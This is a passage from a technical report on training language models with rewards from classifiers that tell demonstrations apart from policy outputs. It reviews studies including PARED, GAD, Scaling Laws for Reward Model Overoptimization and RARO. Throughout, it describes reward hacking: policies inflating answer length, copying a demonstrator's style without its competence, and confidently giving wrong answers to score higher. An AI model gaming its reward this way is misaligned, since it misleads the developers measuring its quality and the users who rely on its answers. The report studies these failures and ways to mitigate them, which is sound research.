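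Even the finished model is sensitive to wording. Dou and colleagues publish its scores for several answers to the question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The reference was one sentence giving the correct number, three.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| The reference, word for word | 0.690 |
| Correct, in a different short sentence | −1.341 |
| Correct, with the letters written out | −6.476 |
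| Correct total after a miscount | −9.289 |
| The reference with "2" in place of "3" | −9.523 |

Correct answers score above wrong ones, and a near-copy of the reference with one wrong digit scores poorly, so the reward depends on more than overlap. But writing out the letters lowers a correct answer's score by 7.2 points, compared with 10.2 for the wrong digit in the near-copy. For a one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*, an original and accurate joke scored −6.918, while a copy of the reference that replaced the spice and sandworms with magic and dark wizards scored −7.711, less than a point lower. These two hand-picked examples show that variety among policies has not removed the influence of style on the reward, but they cannot show how often style outweighs content.

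Preliminary tests by Dou and colleagues suggest that a reference from a different prompt can work if the reasoning is similar. If further tests confirm this, using references in several styles might weaken the reward model's preference for any one style.

### Preference data from two different models

The same problem can occur in ordinary preference data. In delta learning, a larger model writes every chosen answer and a smaller one from the same family writes every rejected answer. Nobody compares the two answers, so the "preference" label only records which model wrote each one. Earlier work found that such pairs could train a model about as well as pairs ranked by a judge.

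Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a single yes-or-no feature predicts the label in such data. If the feature appears in a share p_c of the larger model's answers and p_r of the smaller model's, the best rule based on it alone is right with probability

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

This is the same quantity as the AUC given earlier for the quotation-mark example, which was 0.95 for curly marks alone and 0.60 for correctness alone. More data would not change either figure. The formula can understate the problem. For example, one model may use headings more often than the other in mathematics and less often elsewhere, so that their overall shares are the same. A policy can still use the feature, because its output can depend on the type of question.

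To measure the damage, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset made for a small open model, OLMo2-1B. Several models had written its answers, and another model had judged them. The researchers kept the prompts but had Qwen3-4B write all the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B all the rejected ones. They used DPO to train six models from several families on the original data and, separately, on the new version. All six improved on average with the original data. With the new version, three got worse, and the other three either stayed level or improved much less.

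Other pairs of writers, including some in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, did little better. OLMo2-1B gained an average of 4.80 points from the original data but lost an average of 0.14 points across the pairs from the replacements. The loss in these runs divides each answer's log-probability by its length, which should already reduce any bias towards long answers.

The original dataset had both more writers and a judge, so this comparison alone does not show which helped. Curci and colleagues also tried a larger pool of writers without a judge, still treating the bigger model's answer as the better one. This recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models they trained, so variety among the writers seems to help even when the labels are no better.

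Their analysis also indicates that using many writers stops a feature from predicting the label only if the feature is equally common, on average, in chosen and rejected answers. If stronger models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label however many models the developer adds. The variety must also exist within each kind of task. If one pair of models writes all the mathematics and another pair writes all the code, each pair's habits will predict the label as well as before.

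## What happens when a model is optimised against a fixed reward

However carefully a developer chooses the two sets of texts, the reward will reflect some irrelevant differences between them. The harm these do depends on how far training moves the policy towards high scores and whether the developer updates the classifier during training. The simplest case is a frozen reward, which the developer fits once and never changes.

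### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let q be the policy before this stage of training. The classifier learned to tell q's outputs from the demonstrations, and a KL penalty of weight β keeps the new policy π near q. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

To find the best π, multiply q by exp(r/β) and divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Call the result π\*. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π\*/q) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective leaves

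$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore proportional to q exp(r/β), the result that DPO relies on. If the reward is the exact log density ratio, log(p/q), this becomes

$$\pi^* \propto q\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which is SPIN's update with β in place of λ. As there, a weight of 1 gives the demonstration distribution and a smaller weight overshoots it. Suppose the demonstrator writes one response twice as often as the policy does, and another equally often. Doubling the odds of the first against the second would match the demonstrator, but at β = 0.1 the best policy multiplies them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

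The overshoot depends on the scale of the rewards as well as the penalty weight β, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. A classifier that separates its training data perfectly produces larger logits the longer it trains, so a penalty that looked strong enough can turn out to be too weak.

### An example with length

Suppose that length is the only difference between the sources. The policy's answers average 400 tokens and the demonstrations 500, and both lengths follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, s. The log density ratio for an answer of ℓ tokens is then

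$$\log\frac{p}{q} = \frac{100\,(\ell-450)}{s^2}$$

so every extra token adds the same amount to the reward. Multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential in ℓ moves its mean and leaves its spread unchanged. Here the new mean is 400 + 100/β. At β = 0.1 the best policy averages 400 + 100/0.1 = 1,400 tokens, nearly three times the demonstrators' average. The standard deviation drops out because a narrower spread makes each extra token more rewarding but also makes the KL penalty for moving heavier.

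Using log D as the reward reduces the overshoot, because log D is nearly flat once an answer is clearly longer than the policy's usual output. The table assumes a standard deviation of 100 tokens, which affects only the last column.

| KL weight β | Average length with the logit as reward | Average length with log D as reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 450 |
| 0.1 | 1,400 | about 600 |
| 0.01 | 10,400 | about 780 |

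With log D, the policy stops halfway to the demonstrations at a weight of 1, but still overshoots them at the small weights developers often use. These positions are averages for the best possible policy, and a short training run may end well before reaching them.

AUC shows when the policy has been over-optimised. In this example, it starts at 0.76, falls to 0.5 when the policy matches the demonstrations, and then drops below 0.5 as the frozen classifier begins to rate the policy's longer answers above the demonstrations.

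### Answers the classifier never saw

The formula in the example is exact at any length, but a real classifier learns its scores from training data. If that data contains few answers above 1,000 tokens, the classifier has to extrapolate to score a 1,500-token answer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, even though extra length stops helping at some point. They also report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Tien and colleagues' robot arm failed in the same way when it spun faster than in any training episode.

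The direction of the error depends on the data. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses a frozen critic, a network trained to predict how well a response will turn out, as the reward for reasoning problems. Long responses were more often wrong, so the critic's scores fell with length, and a policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning altogether. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

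### Copying the style without the competence

The derivation also assumes that the policy can become any distribution. A small model cannot become as knowledgeable as a large one by training on a score, but it can easily copy the large one's layout. In the quotation-mark example, a policy that learned only the punctuation would get 93% of the available gain in the average logit without correcting any answers.

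Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more troubling version of this argument in *Against mimicry*, a post hosted on Arbital. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks, succeeding 95% of the time in about three seconds and otherwise knocking the pile over. The robot can knock the blocks over just as a person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. The person wants the robot to stack the blocks, even slowly, but by many natural measures its best imitation is to fail every time. The robot's reverse KL divergence from the person is then log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that.

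A weak language model may face a similar choice. When it doesn't know an answer, it would do best to say so. A stronger demonstrator usually does know, so the demonstrations rarely contain such admissions, and a source classifier would tend to penalise them. A confident wrong answer looks more like a demonstration. Updating the classifier would not remove this problem, because the demonstrator would still be more capable than the model.

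In a follow-up, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, Christiano suggests that the demonstrator should adapt too. The person always completes the task, but tries to do it in a way that the classifier will label as the machine's. This method can teach the machine a task only if both can do it in ways the classifier cannot distinguish. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the method teaches no movement. The person also has to understand the classifier well enough to know what it would misclassify. Demonstrations collected in advance cannot adapt, although a developer could ask a strong model for answers that a weaker one could plausibly have written.

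### PARED and its frozen reward

The clearest language-model test of a frozen source-trained reward is the one Wiliński and colleagues ran with their method, PARED. It reduces each answer to eight named features before the classifier sees it:

- ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, which a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, gives on a scale from 1 to 10;
- five numbers for how much of the answer belongs to each of five topics, which an algorithm derives from the words used;
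- length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The classifier is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and the products of every pair, so a developer can read its weights directly. The reward is log D. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations by answering 2,000 HH-RLHF prompts twice, once for adults and once for children. Each audience has its own classifier, while a single Qwen2.5-3B policy writes for both.

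In the run where answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, the policy had already had supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. Length had a positive weight in both frozen classifiers (2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children), as did its square (2.75 and 0.88). Through these terms alone, the increase in length adds about 2.4 to the adult logit and 2.1 to the child logit. Through other terms, a higher helpfulness rating reduces the reward for length, and a higher harmlessness rating increases it.

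The final AUC of 0.076 is the average of 0.094 for adults and 0.057 for children. By then, the policy's typical length had moved about 950 tokens away from GPT-5.1's.

Simple overshooting does not fully explain this result. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, slightly fewer than the policy's answers at the start of training, so a reward based only on the difference in averages would have favoured shorter answers. The weights on length must have come from something else, perhaps a wider spread of lengths among the demonstrations or the way length varies with the other features. Chance may also have contributed. After supervised fine-tuning, the two sources were almost indistinguishable, with an AUC of 0.522 when training began, so a classifier had little real difference to learn. A frozen run that started from the original Qwen model, where the initial AUC was 0.831, did not show the same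 growth in length, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

As a control, the researchers repeated the run but kept refitting the classifiers on the policy's recent answers during training. Average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and AUC ended near 0.54. They also repeated both versions without the length feature. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare each policy's answers with the original Qwen model's, in both orders, and left out pairs where its verdict changed with the order.

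| Starting point | Reward | Win rate, eight features | Win rate, without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Frozen | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Original model | Refitted | 72.1% | 84.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Frozen | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Refitted | 85.8% | 84.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 79.0%, so training on the frozen reward appears to have undone most of its benefit. The policy trained on the refitted reward beat the one trained on the frozen reward in 84.2% of direct comparisons. When training started from the original model, it won 53.4%, which is too close to 50% to show which policy was better.

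Without the length feature, freezing the reward made almost no difference. This points to length as the main cause of the damage and shows that a frozen reward can work when the policy has no such feature to exploit. The two columns come from separate rounds of judging, so comparing frozen and refitted rewards within a column is more reliable than comparing across columns.

PARED's gains do not come from source labels alone, because two of its features are quality ratings. The researchers tested this by training directly on the average of the two ratings, with no classifier. Starting from the original Qwen model, this scored 72.4%, about the same as PARED. After supervised fine-tuning, it scored 73.8%, well below PARED's 85.8%, so the demonstrations helped in that case. With Gemma 3 4B as the policy, the ratings alone scored higher than PARED after supervised fine-tuning, at 75.9% compared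 with 61.8%.

A third test used prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2. PARED scored 71.7% when it started from the original Qwen model and 66.6% when it started after supervised fine-tuning, while supervised fine-tuning alone scored 56.1%.

Closer imitation doesn't explain all of the improvement either. PARED with refitting moved the policy's features much closer to those of the GPT-5.1 demonstrations when training started from the original Qwen model. When training started after supervised fine-tuning, the features moved further away, even though the judge rated the answers higher.

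Wiliński and colleagues list several limits. All the demonstrations came from models, not people. A single judge model graded the answers, and it may favour certain styles or lengths. The intervals around the win rates do not account for variation between training runs. The researchers tested only one set of features and two audiences. They claim only that refitting suppressed this particular failure, not that it prevents reward hacking in general. They note that in VARL, a concurrent method, classifiers that read whole stories exploited length even though they were updated throughout training.

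### Separating sources and ranking answers

In the best-of-16 experiment described earlier, the modest overall gain came mostly from the answers for children, where the classifier's top-scoring answer beat a random alternative in 62.7% of decided comparisons. For adults it won 54.1%, with a 95% interval from 48.8% to 59.3%, so the classifier may have done no better than chance on those answers.

A high AUC may not help with selection. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every demonstration ends with an offer of further help and no policy output does. A classifier that checked only for this offer would have an AUC of 1 but would give all 16 candidates the same score. Better separation can even make ranking worse if the classifier achieves it by relying on such a feature instead of correctness.

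Reinforcement learning also depends on ranking, because it favours the policy's higher-scoring answers to a prompt over its lower-scoring ones. The closing offer would not affect training at first, because none of those answers would contain it. But length varies in almost any group of answers, so training can start to favour longer ones from the first update.

### How quality rises and then falls

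Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation systematically in 2022, using preference labels. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the frozen proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

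At first both scores rose. After a while the gold score peaked and fell, while the proxy's score generally kept rising. Two formulas describe the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - c\log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and c are constants fitted to each method and reward model. The constant a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and c sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that quality peaks at d = a/(2c) for best-of-N and at d = e^(a/c − 1) for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

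Larger proxies had a smaller c, so quality fell more slowly. A larger policy gained less from training and did not over-optimise more, though the team compared only two sizes. More data helped as well, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than guessing.

A KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would, but did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. It fits the derivation above, in which β determines how far the policy moves but not which answers the reward favours.

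They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. If each of k new models covers an equal share of the distance and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by c·d·log k.

Methods like DPO show the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. This is a concern for source-trained rewards because the policy is often small and the demonstrator large.

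Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to the picture. They derive a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain, which is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of preference comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows. Allowing more divergence than log M supports brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score grew with the amount of data about as the formula predicts. The team used best-of-N and a reweighting of existing answers, and did not train a policy.

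Both studies assume that each label reflects the gold score, so more labels bring the proxy closer to that score. The outlook is worse with source labels, because more of them only bring a classifier closer to the density ratio, which includes the shortcuts.

### Limiting the reward

If very high scores are the least trustworthy, a developer can reduce their influence on training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this, using a reward model trained on preferences and a Gemma 2 policy with 2 billion parameters. With the unmodified reward, the score kept rising while the policy's win rate fell. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, and so did capping the reward.

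Their own method rewards the policy with

$$\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where r_ref is the reward model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the policy's answer beats the reference. It rises fastest when the two answers score about the same, as they do early in training, and levels off once the policy's answer is clearly ahead. On one benchmark it beat the alternatives by at least 5 percentage points, and it held up over two passes through the data.

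One failed method used log σ(r − c), with c set above most of the reference answers' scores. This is the log D curve shifted by c, so using log D does not guarantee that a model won't hack the reward. Fu and colleagues also accept that hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough, and they present their method as a way to give developers more time to stop. Shaping doesn't change the order of the scores, so if a source classifier ranks a padded answer above a concise one, the padded answer will still rank higher after shaping, though by a smaller margin.

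Another approach restricts how the policy changes. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole. Its true score peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero within two passes through the data. When they restricted weight changes to directions taken from a short period of supervised training on clean data, the true score stayed above 0.5. Their reward was not learned, and they describe the work as preliminary. The method also requires clean training data, which in this report's setting would mean demonstrations. Supervised training on demonstrations also teaches their style, so the permitted directions might include the shortcut.

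### When copying surface features is harmless

Copying a demonstrator's style is harmless if the policy matches it exactly and stops there. Curly quotation marks are fine, and so are 532-token answers if good answers are that long. But nothing in a frozen reward stops the policy at the demonstrator's level, except in theory when the reward is the exact log density ratio and the KL weight is 1. The experiments described here did not use that combination. In PARED's frozen run, the policy's answers started slightly longer than the demonstrations and kept growing.

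Some surface features are also harmless only when the demonstrator uses them. A precise figure or a confident tone is useful from a writer who knows the subject. If a weaker model copies the tone without the knowledge, its errors become harder to notice, even if it sounds confident only as often as the demonstrator.

Training a model to score higher on resemblance to human-written text can make its output less like that text, as an experiment in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) shows. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict the next line in everyday conversations. The reward came from a fixed judge model, not a source classifier. The judge scored how closely each generated reply matched the meaning of the real one and how much of the real reply's information it included.

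The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the average log-probability the model gave to the real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, or to −10.2 when the model could reason before answering. The replies became wordy and overly agreeable. In blind comparisons with the real replies by two people, the judge-trained models never won. The untrained model won 36.5% of the time, and supervised fine-tuning on the same human dialogue raised this to 47.25%, close to the 50% expected if people could not tell the difference.

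## Retraining the reward model during optimisation

A frozen classifier has learned only how the demonstrations differ from the answers the policy gave before training. Online refitting retrains the classifier on the policy's recent answers, so the reward reflects the current differences. In PARED's control run, this kept the average answer to 648 tokens, compared with 1,480 under the frozen reward.

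### A second round of the quotation-mark example

In the quotation-mark example, the demonstrations are correct 80% of the time and use curly marks 95% of the time, while the policy starts at 60% and 5%. The first classifier rewards curly marks far more than correctness, so the policy learns to use curly marks first.

Suppose the model now uses curly marks in 95% of its answers and is still right 60% of the time. The demonstrations and the model's outputs now use curly marks equally often, so a new classifier gives the marks a value of zero and ranks answers by correctness alone.

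| Policy when the developer refits | Correcting a wrong answer | Switching to curly marks | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, 5% curly | 0.98 | 5.89 | 0.96 |
| 60% right, 95% curly | 0.98 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 70% right, 95% curly | 0.54 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 80% right, 95% curly | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% right, 99.9% curly | 0.98 | −3.96 | 0.62 |

AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.60 between the first two rows, so the second classifier is much worse at telling the sources apart. It still works much better as a reward.

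In the last row, the policy has overshot. Straight marks are now rarer in its answers than in the demonstrations, so the new classifier rewards them. The same applies to length. In the earlier example, where the demonstrations average 500 tokens, a refitted classifier stops rewarding extra length once the policy's answers also average 500, and penalises it once they average more.

### When refitting fails

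The correction can itself go too far. Suppose that in every round the policy trains all the way to the optimum for the current classifier, with a KL penalty of weight β towards the previous round's policy. Its distance from the demonstrator, measured in log-odds, is then multiplied each round by

$$1 - \frac{1}{\beta}$$

As with SPIN, weights below 1 make the policy overshoot. At β = ½ the factor is −1, so the policy keeps alternating between using curly marks in 5% of its answers and in 99.99%. With smaller weights, the swings keep growing. The usual way to prevent this is to refit the classifier after every small step, so that the policy never changes much based on one classifier's scores.

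A classifier that trains only on the latest answers can also forget how to recognise earlier faults. For example, once the policy has stopped inventing facts, its recent answers contain few examples of that fault. The policy can then start inventing facts again and lose little reward until the classifier has relearned to recognise them.

If the demonstrator has a habit that a small policy never learns to imitate, refitting also can't remove that difference, and every new classifier will detect it. An exact classifier would still give correctness its 0.98, but a trained network may not, because gradient starvation slows its learning of other features once one feature separates the sources.

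Even when refitting works as intended, the reward for correctness falls to zero as the policy approaches the demonstrator's 80% accuracy. If the policy reached 90%, correct answers would score 0.81 lower than wrong ones, because errors would be more typical of the demonstrator than of the policy. Refitting therefore has the same limit as SPIN, which is the demonstrator's level.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

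The best-known test of refitting on language models is Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), developed at Microsoft Research and described in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The demonstrations were answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The policies were five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

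The source classifier is a copy of the policy with an extra output layer that turns the last token's internal state into a single score. Training has two stages:

1. In a warm-up lasting one pass through the data, the policy does supervised fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers while the classifier learns to score those answers above the policy's.
2. For two more passes, the policy and the classifier take turns. For each prompt the policy writes eight answers, the classifier scores them, and the policy takes a reinforcement learning step. The classifier then trains on eight pairs, each containing GPT-5-Chat's answer and one of the policy's.

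The classifier uses the pairwise Bradley–Terry loss, and its raw score is the reward. The reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer only with the others for the same prompt. It converts a score rᵢ into an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and makes answers with positive advantages more probable. The KL weight was only 0.001.

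GPT-4o evaluated the results by writing its own answer to each test prompt and then rating both that answer and the policy's. A score of 50 means the two were rated equally. On 500 held-out LMSYS prompts, GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, and its answers averaged 329 tokens.

| Policy | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 (339 tokens) | 47.5 (318) | 48.9 (438) |
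| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 (345) | 49.2 (320) | 50.8 (414) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 (322) | 50.6 (319) | 52.1 (439) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 (334) | 47.6 (329) | 48.1 (372) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 (329) | 49.7 (320) | 50.3 (395) |

GAD also beat supervised fine-tuning for all five policies on three test sets from other sources, where fine-tuning sometimes made a policy worse. Human raters compared three of the policies with their earlier versions. In almost every comparison, they preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

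Both warm-up steps improved the results. For Qwen2.5-7B, skipping the fine-tuning lowered the LMSYS score from 50.8 to 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the classifier recognising the policy's answers too easily at first. Skipping the classifier's warm-up lowered the score to 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning alone. The 3-billion-parameter policy did worse with a larger classifier, scoring 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter classifier and 48.9 with one the same size as the policy.

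The choice of loss also made a difference. The 3B policy scored 47.9 with ordinary cross-entropy instead of 48.9. The two losses have the same optimum, apart from a constant for each prompt, so the gap must come from how training proceeds.

### How stable is GAD?

Chi and colleagues compared refitting the classifier during policy training with keeping it frozen. For the frozen version, they fine-tuned the policy for one pass, held it fixed while the classifier trained on the policy's answers for two passes, and then trained the policy against the finished classifier. Reward hacking appeared after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. They report that GAD, the method that refits the classifier, stayed stable for thousands of steps with no sign of hacking.

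The result with the frozen classifier agrees with PARED's, even though this classifier used the whole text and PARED's used only eight features. Refitting prevented the runaway growth. The claim of "no sign of reward hacking" is harder to accept, because GAD's answers on the LMSYS prompts were 13% to 33% longer than GPT-5-Chat's. Fine-tuning had brought every policy to within about 4% of GPT-5-Chat's length, so the extra tokens came from the adversarial stage.

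The paper says that GAD keeps the original model's length distribution, but on the LMSYS prompts Qwen2.5-3B's responses went from 339 tokens to 438. The claim is roughly true on most of the other test sets. The published lengths may also understate the growth during training, because the researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose length was "within an acceptable range", which they don't define.

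Some of the extra length may be useful detail. But the judge was instructed to consider the "level of detail", which could favour long answers whether or not the detail helps. The 14-billion-parameter policy scored slightly higher than GPT-5-Chat, the model it was imitating, with answers a third longer. Without a comparison at equal length, we cannot tell how much of GAD's lead over fine-tuning comes from better content.

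It is also odd that the answers grew at all, because a refitted classifier should penalise a policy for writing more than the demonstrator, other things being equal. Longer answers probably had more of the structure or detail that the classifier associated with GPT-5-Chat. The paper has some evidence for this, since the fine-tuned 14B policy shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD policy did, yet scored lower. Chi and colleagues conclude that GAD captures the "global stylistic characteristics" of GPT-5-Chat, so even on their account it is partly transferring style.

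### Keeping old answers as negative examples

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, Meta AI, September 2026) addresses forgetting by changing only what the classifier trains on. A pool holds the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, GPT-5-Chat's answer and an answer the policy wrote earlier. Half of every classifier batch comes from the pool and half from the current policy. The old answers replace new ones, so the classifier does no extra training. The policy still learns only from its new answers.

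The pool changes the reward that the classifier converges to. With h for the distribution of old answers, q for the current policy and p for the demonstrations, the optimal score is

$$\log\frac{p}{\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 h} + C(x)$$

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of answer, A and B. The demonstrator writes A 80% of the time, the policy currently writes it 20% of the time, and the pooled answers are evenly split between the two. A would score 2.77 higher than B without the pool but scores only 2.01 higher with it, so a brief swing in the policy has less effect on the reward.

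The same inertia can prolong a shortcut. When the policy has just gone from 5% curly marks to 95%, the pool still holds its old answers, so only half of the negative examples have curly marks. The classifier therefore still adds 2.94 for using them, three times what it adds for correctness. Without the pool, it would already add nothing for curly marks. The delay should be short because the pool covers only about 16 training steps, but a pool covering more steps would prolong it.

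Ma and colleagues prove that pooling makes the reward more accurate if it removes more variance than the squared bias it adds. They assume this condition without measuring it, so the evidence that pooling helps is experimental. They trained two policies on the same GPT-5-Chat answers that GAD used, and three judge models scored the policies on four test sets. The scores below are averages over those sets, and 50 again means parity with a reference answer.

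| Policy | Judge | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD | With old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
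| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool added 1.0 to 2.0 points to GAD's average and raised the score in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and test set. Those combinations share prompts and answers, so they are far from independent. The results in the table are also less favourable to GAD than those in the original paper. For Qwen2.5-7B, GAD scored only 0.1 points higher than supervised fine-tuning under one judge.

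The researchers also recorded how often the classifier scored GPT-5-Chat's answer above a fresh answer from the policy. In one run of 748 updates, the rate for GAD's classifier averaged 89.4%, but it fell below 50% six times, once to 41.4%. With the pool, the rate averaged 90.3% and fell below 50% once, to 46.1%. If the policy sometimes gets ahead of a classifier that has forgotten something, the rate should dip like this, but the measurement can't separate changes in the classifier from changes in the policy.

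Despite the dips, the classifier still picked out GPT-5-Chat's answer about nine times in ten on average throughout adversarial training. PARED's refitted classifier, which used only eight features, ended close to chance. A network that reads the full text evidently keeps finding differences that a 7-billion-parameter policy doesn't remove, and nobody has established whether these differences concern quality or style. Ma and colleagues report no answer lengths, so their results don't show whether the pool reduces padding or adds to it.

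*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stabilises robot control differently, by training a second model on the demonstrations and continually retraining it alongside the policy. This model supplies a source-based reward and a target action for each situation the policy reaches, because the learned reward may be unreliable far from the demonstrations. Using both signals worked better than using either alone.

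### A critic that compares two answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies refitting to reasoning problems in a method called Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO). Its critic is a language model that sees an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question and can reason before deciding which is the expert's. Reinforcement learning trains both the critic and the policy, rewarding the critic for identifying the expert answer and the policy for producing answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's.

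Two of its stabilising measures address problems described above. The critic can output a tie, so it doesn't have to prefer one answer when both are equally good. It also trains on a mixture of old and new policy answers to limit forgetting, as VARL does with its replay buffer.

On Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle), the DeepMath mathematics problems and poetry writing, RARO did better than other methods that lack an automatic answer checker. The Countdown and DeepMath results are the stronger evidence against shortcuts, since a program can check the final answer and padding doesn't make it correct. They are also favourable cases for RARO, because a short arithmetic expression leaves little room for the writer's style, so correctness is one of the few things a critic can use. Comparing two answers side by side does not by itself make the critic judge quality, because its task is still to identify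 each answer's source.

### Calibrating rewards within a group

The second September 2026 paper concerns a mismatch between the classifier's task and the policy's. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, point out that GRPO learns only from score differences among the policy's own answers, while the classifier's loss compares those answers with a demonstration. For one prompt with N policy answers, the loss satisfies

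$$\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\left(1+e^{\,r_i-r_{\text{demo}}}\right) \;\ge\; \log\left(1+e^{\,\bar r-r_{\text{demo}}}\right)$$

where r̄ is the average of the policy's scores. The two sides are equal only when all N scores are the same. For any given average, then, the classifier has the lowest loss when it does not distinguish between the policy's answers at all. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when the scores are almost identical it magnifies whatever small differences remain, including noise.

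The best possible classifier would still give different answers different scores, because the log density ratio varies between answers and a classifier that ignored this would do worse over many prompts. But no term in the loss preserves those differences on a particular prompt. In a GAD run with Qwen2.5-3B, about 8.5% of groups had a spread in scores of less than 15% of the overall spread, and this proportion hardly changed during training.

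The proposed method, Groupwise Reward Geometry Conditioning (GRGC), makes two changes. It adds a term to the classifier's loss that sorts the eight scores and pulls them towards eight target values spaced like a sample from a normal distribution:

$$\frac1N\sum_{j}\left(r_{(j)} - \bar r - z_j\right)^2$$

Here r₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th lowest score and zⱼ is the corresponding point of a standard normal distribution. GRGC then standardises the scores within the group and raises their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping the signs, before GRPO uses them. This preserves the order of the scores and widens the gaps at the extremes.

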